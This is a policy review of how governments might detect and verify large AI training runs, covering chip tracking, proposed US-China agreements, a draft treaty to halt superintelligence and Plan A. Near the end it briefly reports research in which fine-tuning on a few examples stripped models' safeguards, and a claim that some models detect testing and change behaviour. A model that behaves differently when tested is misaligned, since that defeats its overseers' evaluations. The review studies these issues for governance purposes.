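Governments might build some of these monitoring systems anyway. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using US export controls to test methods that could later support a wider agreement. That seems a practical way to begin, but export checks do not normally cover chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States.

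Membership is a bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would have no access to Chinese companies.

### A bargain between the United States and China

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the same two countries. Any training run above a threshold on chips covered by the agreement would have to be declared in advance and monitored. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get early warning of what the other was doing.

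Each country would pass laws requiring its AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive limited reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If these did not match, it would request managed access to the site, an arrangement that nuclear inspectors already use to protect commercial secrets. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

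This gives a foreign government a way to question a company's records without running the company's regulator. However, the secretariat could compare records only for sites and chips it knew about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods for AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Daley offers his agreement as a test case and does not recommend it as it stands. He assumes both governments want early warning, but a country that expects a lasting lead may prefer secrecy. A real agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

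He also worries about access. Data that prove compliance can also reveal military work or a company's methods, so governments will restrict them. The other side then has less evidence and asks for more access. During test-ban talks in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, but the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

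Even if international inspectors had generous access, national regulators would still do most of the daily work. According to Ansari, inspectors could visit data centres using existing methods, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Daley points out that detecting a training run after the developer has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

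Writing the laws would also take time. Belfield expects his institutions to need years or decades. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules.

### What a state would have to show

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, two for declared uses of computing and two for undeclared ones. National licensing helps more with some of these than with others.

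| What the inspectors must confirm | Example of a private violation | How much licensing helps |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | A company reports less training compute than it used | A lot, because the regulator has figures to test |
| Declared work obeys the rules | A company openly releases a model without a required approval | A lot, because the regulator knows about the model |
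| Known data centres have no large undeclared uses | A cloud customer's training run is missing from the accounts | Partly, because operators must keep accounts but somebody has to check them |
| Nobody has a large undeclared cluster | An armed group runs chips in an unregistered building | Very little, because a group hiding its chips will not apply for a licence |

If all four statements are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale. A violator needs to get past only one of the checks, so the regime is roughly as good as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues note an exception: someone could combine a small violation in a known data centre with another in a hidden one. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

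The fourth subgoal covers clusters run by any actor, whether a ministry or a private militia. A government therefore cannot meet it just by supervising the companies it has licensed. It also has to look for people who have declared nothing, or rely on chip records and intelligence that might lead to them.

### Why the limit is thousands of chips

These checks apply to everyone but cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models carry unusual risks and that projects this large are practical to oversee. Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller clusters and eventually consumer hardware. It would also require more precise measurements, because inspectors often work from samples and estimates, in which a small violation can look like random error.

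Cost is a strong reason to think private groups cannot reach the frontier unseen. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No start-up or academic group could raise that much. He admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or advances in decentralised training let developers manage with less.

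Training at the bottom of the monitored range is far cheaper. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of the training compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The chips would cost $70 million at Colossus's price, and renting them for three months should cost less. Many companies and some criminal organisations could afford that.

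It is less certain whether anyone would notice. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and cautions that this does not establish the smallest size they could find. A cluster of 2,000 chips would be well within Baker and colleagues' limit but only a fifth the size of that facility.

The concern about intrusion is reasonable, but how intrusive monitoring is depends on what the monitor asks for. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments could therefore require owners of a few hundred AI chips to register them without involving ordinary computers, and limit inspections of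 chip use to larger sites.

The limit leaves out smaller training runs and small-scale use of powerful models that already exist. Baker and colleagues concede that such use might still be dangerous. They define the limit by the best chips of the day, so the amount of computing that escapes monitoring will grow as chips improve. They intend monitoring to let governments study the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models, and they do not expect it to keep a particular capability out of private hands forever. This aim is sensible for an agreement about the frontier, but it would not be enough for a permanent ban on models above a fixed level of capability.

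### When several companies do part of the work

Daley separates hidden clusters from training spread over several companies or countries. A hidden cluster is a detection problem because the monitor does not know it exists. With a distributed run, the monitor may know every site, but somebody still has to realise that the jobs belong together, add them up and work out who is responsible, which makes it a problem of accounting and attribution.

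A developer could rent computing from four cloud companies in four countries and have each do a quarter of the work. If the whole run is just above the threshold, each company can truthfully report a job well below it. Trager and colleagues anticipated this and expected reports from data centres to help regulators spot it. But their firewall keeps company records inside each country, so regulators would need to share information about customers to see the whole run. A joint secretariat like Daley's could compare the records, but only for the countries that had joined.

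Baker and colleagues count chips at many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. A developer that rents all the chips would probably count as controlling them. Several owners who each contribute some chips to a shared project might not count as a single entity, so the agreement would need a rule on whether they must declare the project.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide who is to blame. A cloud company or host government should normally notice a violation before an international body does. If it reports the tenant, suspicion falls on the tenant. Otherwise, suspicion falls on the company or government itself. But a government may also stay silent because it doesn't know about the violation. South Korea's government said this was why it did not report the uranium experiments of 2000 for four years. Blaming governments for every training run they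 miss would encourage them to look harder, but could also lead them to keep quiet about a run they discovered late.

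## The view that every AI chip should be tracked, whoever owns it

A government can answer for its companies only if it can find out what they are doing. Supporters of chip tracking want inspectors to have information that doesn't depend on what the government knows. They would record every AI chip as it leaves the factory, follow it to its owner and check how the owner uses it. The same rules would apply whether a ministry, a company or an armed group owned the chip, much as nuclear safeguards apply to uranium regardless of who owns it.

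Suppose a company receives 5,000 chips and tells its government about 3,000. The government's declaration will look complete, but anyone with the manufacturer's sales records can see that 2,000 chips are missing from it and ask about them before the company has trained anything. This early warning is the main attraction of tracking, because AI training leaves few of the lasting traces that helped nuclear inspectors in Iran.

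### Starting at the factory

Very few companies can make chips for frontier training. One of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new AI chips before they reach customers.

Tracking every AI chip would also require access to Chinese factories. Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI computing than Nvidia's do, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A register kept only by the United States and its allies would miss Huawei's chips.

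Supporters prefer tracking every chip to searching for secret data centres partly because they doubt that a search would find them all. Advances in decentralised training could also let many unremarkable sites do the work of one large one. Chips are more closely tied to the activity that an agreement would limit, since a big building with a strong power supply may have nothing to do with AI. Searches would still be necessary, however, to find missing chips if a register showed, for example, that 2,000 were unaccounted for.

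### A draft agreement to halt frontier training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, propose a treaty based on chip tracking. They define *superintelligence* as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had solved the safety problems, which might take decades.

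The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its rules for training would depend on the amount of computing:

- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
- A run below 10²² FLOP would need neither.

The ban would cover models well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will allow 10²⁴ FLOP of training to produce more capable models than it does today.

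To enforce these rules, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to move their chips into such facilities or let inspectors monitor them in place. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Devices built into the chips might later replace some of these visits.

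Member states would have to enforce the limits against people and companies in their territory. Domestic police would work with intelligence agencies to locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, power-use data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Searching for chips already in use would be slow and expensive. Some plans avoid it by monitoring only new chips, which should soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. For example, 100,000 H100s were about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If that stock grew tenfold, they would be 0.05% of it, but they could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours at 40% of their peak speed.

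Scher and colleagues also do not think voluntary registration would be enough. Some owners would refuse, and the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Remote monitoring would not solve this, because owners could decline to install the software on chips that nobody else can find.

### What 16 chips can do

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many university departments and small companies. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% of their peak, the chips would need about five years to reach the ban:

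16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Larger clusters get there much faster.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A private group with 16 chips is therefore no great threat to the ban, but it could pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks on chips that no inspector was monitoring. The coalition would then depend on the group to ask for approval, or on somebody to report it.

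The five-year figure also depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed when they estimate training costs. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so 16 of them would need only two years on those assumptions. Even at the slower rate, 20 such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so the limit relies partly on decentralised training being difficult.

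Better algorithms would weaken it further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, the coalition would have to lower its cluster threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. After five years, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a week. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

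This is why the agreement would restrict research as well as chips. Members would outlaw work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes monitoring harder, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would suggest somebody had done illegal research.

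Chip tracking can do little to enforce the agreement's restrictions on research. A small team can develop an algorithm with very few chips, and may not need its own cluster until it wants to try the method on a large scale. If the restrictions failed, the 16-chip limit would soon fail too, even with a perfect register of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive if a different kind of AI that needs far less computing succeeded.

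They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. But the idea has some public support. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Plan A: keep building, but only in audited sites

A second proposal uses chip tracking to slow AI development rather than stop it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. It published the scenario on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

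Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would gain control of the chips. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors. The governments would first take joint control of new supply, with inspectors making sure that factories sold only to licensed customers. Next they would look for existing chips. Alexander expects the biggest data centres to be hard to hide, and thinks customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would reveal the rest. Finally, the governments would move almost all chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. He estimates that the monitoring equipment would be ready in one or two years.

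Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train models at these sites, below a limit on capability that the two governments would raise together. Each country would still regulate its own companies, but others could check the results, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan. The summary estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

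According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The project was still revising its material in late September, so this estimate may have changed. It is also a forecast, since no government has tried to find every AI chip in its own country or a rival's.

According to the interview summary, about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. If so, governments could reach 98.5% coverage without finding any small owners. The 98.5% estimate therefore mostly reflects coverage of big companies, and is little evidence of whether inspectors would find a private group with a few hundred chips.

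### How long tracking could last

Plan A's timetable depends on how long governments can keep track of the chips. In the scenario, companies speed up training in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when their AI systems roughly match the most gifted humans. Researchers use those systems to work on safety, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for not taking much longer.

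The agreement might collapse. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in trouble within a few years. Alexander therefore wants the plan to achieve its purpose within ten or twenty years.

One of the governments might also have hidden 1.5% of its chips and be training a dangerous military model on them. The AI Futures Project calculates that this hidden effort would take more than ten years to produce an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A third problem is that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware that a university might own. Neither side could then trust a count of the large sites, because the training could be done on scattered machines. Alexander expects this within a few decades.

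These estimates are very uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their modelling needs more work. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. Friedman cites the team's own estimates that Plan A has a 3–15% chance of happening and that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the agreement collapsed, governments might still know where most of the chips were, but they could lose the right to inspect them.

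### How many missing chips an agreement can tolerate

Plan A can tolerate some missing chips because it expects the legal projects to stay ahead. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research and development. The legal projects together have about 200 times as much computing for research as the covert project, which would make progress, but slowly.

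Legal developers could not stay ahead in this way under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, because they would have stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 500,000 chips could pass that limit in less than an hour and a half. A private group with 1,000 missing chips would need 29 days. That group might be too small to matter under Plan A, but its training run would be a serious violation of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, so a register that is good enough for Plan A could be inadequate for theirs.

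In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggests that the American and Chinese governments could probably hide more computing than outsiders could. This seems right, so a plan that can withstand a secret state project should also withstand most private ones, though it may not detect them. Plan A offers reasonable protection against a private group overtaking the leading companies, but much less against one that only wants a model good enough to cause harm.

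The two proposals also treat research in opposite ways. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, partly so that no company could gain a secret lead. A private group with hidden chips could also read this research. One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argues that researchers may discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wants penalties for spreading such knowledge. Others respond that most improvements in algorithms have depended on large amounts of computing, and that Plan A does try to slow these improvements. A defender of the plan adds that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. This is a good reason for openness, but openness also makes unmonitored chips more useful.

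### Privacy, small owners and the power to switch chips off

Critics of Plan A have called it an "Orwellian dystopia" because governments would need to know where every AI chip was. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would also have to publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and show that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

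He compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14 and few people would call the result a police state. The comparison is fair about the burden on industry but less encouraging about detection, because illegal buyers still obtain these drugs.

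Owners of phones and laptops would not need a licence. Astral Codex Ten points out that an H100 chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary computers do not contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might tax or limit it, or require new designs that could not train AI. Without an economic boom caused by AI, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

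He accepts that the plan has drawbacks. He thinks it would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile, although a chip expert's estimate was quite different from his. After 2030, the plan would also ban training new *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Governments would enforce the ban by stopping companies from training such models, without searching anyone's computer for old ones.

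Astral Codex Ten adds that the US government introduced several comparable rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and their customers. The rules were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China. They show that governments can impose such checks on chipmakers, but not how domestic buyers would react to a register covering everyone.

These replies work less well for the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. A laboratory with 24 H100s would have to put them under monitoring or split them up, even if it used them only for medical imaging. Governments would also question researchers who owned no chips. Scher and colleagues say they want to keep the restrictions narrow and use non-invasive methods where they can. They offer small owners little in return for the loss of privacy, beyond the hope that better on-chip devices will reduce inspections.

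They take the risk of authoritarian government more seriously, and concede that officials could abuse a system that gathers AI hardware in a few places and tracks researchers. They would limit this by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and requiring several countries to share control. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will object that the system would definitely reduce freedom to protect against a danger that may never arise.

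Alexander replies to these doubters that governments will not adopt Plan A until the danger is clearer, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. But waiting would make tracking harder. Scher and colleagues warn that inaction will let chips spread further and give governments time to build secret facilities.

Plan A would also give the US and Chinese governments unusual power over private property. The chips would eventually contain software that let either government stop them at any time. Other countries would receive a share of the computing and the profits, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A company in Brazil or India could therefore obey its own government and still lose the use of its chips because the US or China decided to stop them.

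The AI Futures Project expects its plan to spread power more widely than an uncontrolled race would. It predicts that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. Astral Codex Ten expresses less confidence, because a government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models but drop its requirement to publish research.

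## The view that private training will escape monitoring

Licensing companies and tracking chips both depend on inspectors being able to distinguish large-scale AI training from other computing. Some sceptics think this would take far more control over computing than a free society should accept. Others doubt that rival governments would ever let inspectors in. A simpler objection is that a small group doesn't need to train a powerful model if it can download one.

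### Mueller's argument that AI is ordinary computing

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024), a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI governance is a meaningless concept because AI applications are so varied and so "indistinguishable from computing". He attributes progress in AI to improvements in all four parts of a worldwide "digital ecosystem" (computing devices, networks, data and software), and argues that the problems people blame on AI had already appeared as the internet grew.

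In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller applies this to five proposals for governing AI. He finds that real authority over AI would require control of all four parts of the ecosystem, or "total control of distributed computing" (work shared among many connected machines). He would rather regulate particular applications. For instance, a bank regulator would deal with software that approves loans.

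If a monitor watched only chips, a developer training in secret could compensate with better software or spread the work over a network of less powerful machines. The monitor would then have to watch software and networks too, and would end up watching everyone, because everyone uses them.

But Mueller's claim is about applications. To conclude that training would escape a monitor, we must also assume that dangerous training will run on machines nobody can distinguish from the rest. That assumption is false today for the largest training runs, which use specialised chips that make up a tiny share of all chips. An agreement could list those chips without defining AI. US export controls already identify restricted chips by their performance, as Ansari explains, although he adds that the controls provide no way to check what happens to a chip after its sale.

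The premise is much closer to the truth for small models, which people can run and modify on consumer hardware. It would also become true of more powerful models if falling compute needs let developers train them on ordinary machines. Mueller's argument is therefore a good reason not to try to keep a fixed level of capability out of private hands forever, but a poor reason to oppose monitoring frontier training while that still takes thousands of AI chips.

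### Would governments agree to it?

Mueller also directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group that makes a more political case. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replied by quoting the group's earlier research. According to that research, an effective moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. The big powers would not trust one another enough to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their most advanced hardware and software, and would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors could detect cheating reliably, nobody could force a large country to comply. If a moratorium did work, it would involve "systematic surveillance" of computing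 worldwide.

The group also draws on its own attempt to promote a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what such a body needed to do, but rival states would not commit to it.

This is a serious objection to the chances of a treaty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

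The objection is weaker when the violator is a company. China or the United States can defy other governments, but a company that deceives its own government is still subject to that government's police and courts. The demand for "every firm" also seems too strong, because a firm without many chips cannot carry out a large training run, whether or not it agrees with the treaty. The hardest companies to stop would be those whose governments want the training to go ahead.

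### Objections to an IAEA for AI

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The research institute Chatham House disagreed, arguing in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the nuclear model to work well.

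AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes this argument more fully. It argues that nuclear controls relied on a unique global consensus about the danger, and that AI has no comparable consensus. Most uses of AI are commercial, and its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* disputes the danger itself, attributing fears of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, to three related fallacies.

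Without agreement on the danger, governments will find it harder to choose a training threshold and to justify intrusive inspections. However, if the value of AI rises gradually, monitoring can be less strict, since one missed training run would give its owner only a modest advantage. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it a lasting lead, but considers the concept unproven. People who expect such a lead need much better monitoring than people who don't, so they disagree about whether detection is good enough partly because they disagree about what AI will become.

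AI Frontiers' second objection is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a group of suppliers can keep from everybody else. It accepts that chips come closest, but points to large-scale smuggling into China and expects Chinese manufacturers to catch up. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the $35,000 per chip used earlier, that would be about 4,600 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine weeks at 40% of their peak speed. Such a training run could have finished before the authorities acted.

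An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) replies that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and that advanced AI models cannot exist without advanced chips. This is true of training at the frontier. Smuggling makes a register of chips less complete, but a private group still has to get thousands of chips from somewhere.

The reply may not hold for long. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to build meters into chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks chip manufacturing may stay concentrated for only about as long as the whole process would take, which is five and a half to eight years. If governments wait for perfect hardware, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few factories through which they could introduce it.

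Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises the separate problem that nobody can count an AI model's capabilities the way inspectors count nuclear equipment. He assesses the IAEA against six criteria from political theory and rates its accountability as strong, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. A test of an AI model can show that it is able to do something but cannot prove that it is unable to, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

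This would be a serious problem for Plan A, which limits how capable models may become. It matters much less for an agreement that limits training compute, because inspectors would be looking for chips and the work done on them. A secret run above the threshold would be a violation even if the model were harmless. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, so inspectors could enforce the limit perfectly and still miss a dangerous model trained below it.

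### Dependence on state consent

Rost gives a lower rating, strained, to the IAEA's power to correct violations. Any state can leave the NPT with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against an ally. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the legal weaknesses are real. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage similarly argues that an AI agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, even if it knew where the biggest data centres were and could inspect them.

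An AI agency would have the same weaknesses. A company in a member state could not opt out, because national law would bind it, but it might move its work to a country outside the agreement or persuade its government to leave. The need for consent would therefore do little to hinder the search for a rogue company in a cooperative country, but would hinder it greatly if the host government supported the company.

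Governments could also reject the IAEA as an institution and still borrow its methods. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping bodies to govern AI, with no single agency in charge. Krawec assesses the IAEA's tools one at a time, so governments could keep the useful ones. AI Frontiers itself prefers models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards. Trager and colleagues, who also want international monitoring, propose a similar scheme.

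### How much detection is enough

Arms control has rarely required monitors to detect every violation, though sceptics sometimes write as if a monitor that misses anything has failed. In 1963, when Moscow and Washington were arguing over whether to hold three or seven inspections a year, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations.

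The chance of detection needed to deter a company depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that an undeclared run would earn a company *G* if nobody noticed and cost it *L* if somebody did. With a probability of detection *p*, the run has a negative expected value when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the company would gain $500 million but could lose $2 billion in fines and cancelled contracts, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. For a group that hoped for the same gain but had only $50 million to lose, the chance would have to be about 91%. Someone who wants to do harm and does not expect to survive may not be deterred at all.

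Partial detection is thus a good answer to the sceptics for large companies, which have a lot to lose and many employees who could report them. It is a weaker answer for criminal networks and armed groups, because monitoring has to find their chips before the training run is finished or make chips so hard to obtain that training takes much longer. Such a delay would give governments the time to prepare that Baker and colleagues want, but it would not be enough to enforce a permanent ban.

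### Using a model that somebody else has trained

Small groups can download an open-weight model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, more easily than they can train a model themselves. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes. Free tools can run compressed versions on consumer hardware, so users don't need a cloud company that might notice what they are doing.

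Users can also remove a model's safeguards through *fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of two models with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The two were an open-weight model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through the company's service.

No practical training threshold would catch this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens would therefore take:

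6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does that much arithmetic in about 18 minutes. The amount is about 1/24,000 of 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues.

| How a group obtains a powerful model | Would monitoring large training runs reveal it? | What else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one from scratch | Yes, if the monitor can find the chips or the run | Control over chip sales and rentals |
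| Downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it | No | Rules that apply before the developer releases the model |
| Steals the weights of a closed model | No | Security at the company that holds them |
| Trains a smaller model on a closed model's answers (*distillation*) | Only if the new run is itself large | Limits on customers' access, and watermarks that help reveal copying |

How much time training limits can gain depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Gomes cites DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company working under strict US export controls released in January 2025. It reportedly rivalled the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. If so, the lag was then very short. But one release is weak evidence of the usual lag, which may have changed since and may vary by skill. A criminal who wants a model to write fraudulent emails probably does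 not have to wait, but a group that wants an ability found only in the newest closed models has to wait for open ones to catch up.

The lag hardly matters for a strict treaty, because DeepSeek-R1 is already well over the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A small group can therefore download a model that their agreement would forbid the group to train.

This is the sceptics' most successful argument, but monitoring would still be useful. Every powerful open-weight model is first trained by a developer with enough computing to do it, and such developers are much easier to find than the people who later download their models. An agreement that limited training by these developers would also limit what small groups could download in future. Monitoring would need to be combined with rules on release, such as Plan A's proposed ban on new open-weight models.

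Gomes warns that rules on releasing models would most hurt countries that cannot train their own. He reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the kind of chips used for AI. If countries that cannot train models lose access to open ones, some of their users will turn to unsupervised suppliers. He would allow wide distribution of most models but tie the most powerful ones to approved hardware, so that a stolen copy would not run elsewhere. The technology for this isn't ready for frontier models. Most of today's secure computing systems rely on ordinary processors, which in one test ran language models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips.

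For now, protection against the theft of model weights will depend mainly on the developer's own security. A monitor could confirm every figure in a company's training declaration and still miss an employee copying the weights a week later. No agreement can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments can regulate only how people use those models, which is the approach Mueller recommends for AI in general.

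## Whether governments can see and report what their own companies train

The laws in force or due by December 2026 require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but they rarely require anyone to tell the government that a training run has begun. Most plans for an international agreement nevertheless assume that a government knows about the large training runs on its territory and will tell other governments about them.

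### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to letting a government see what its companies train. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since large runs take months of planning, the notice should often arrive before training ends. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

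But the Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so a developer that does not release its model may not have to give notice. It also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

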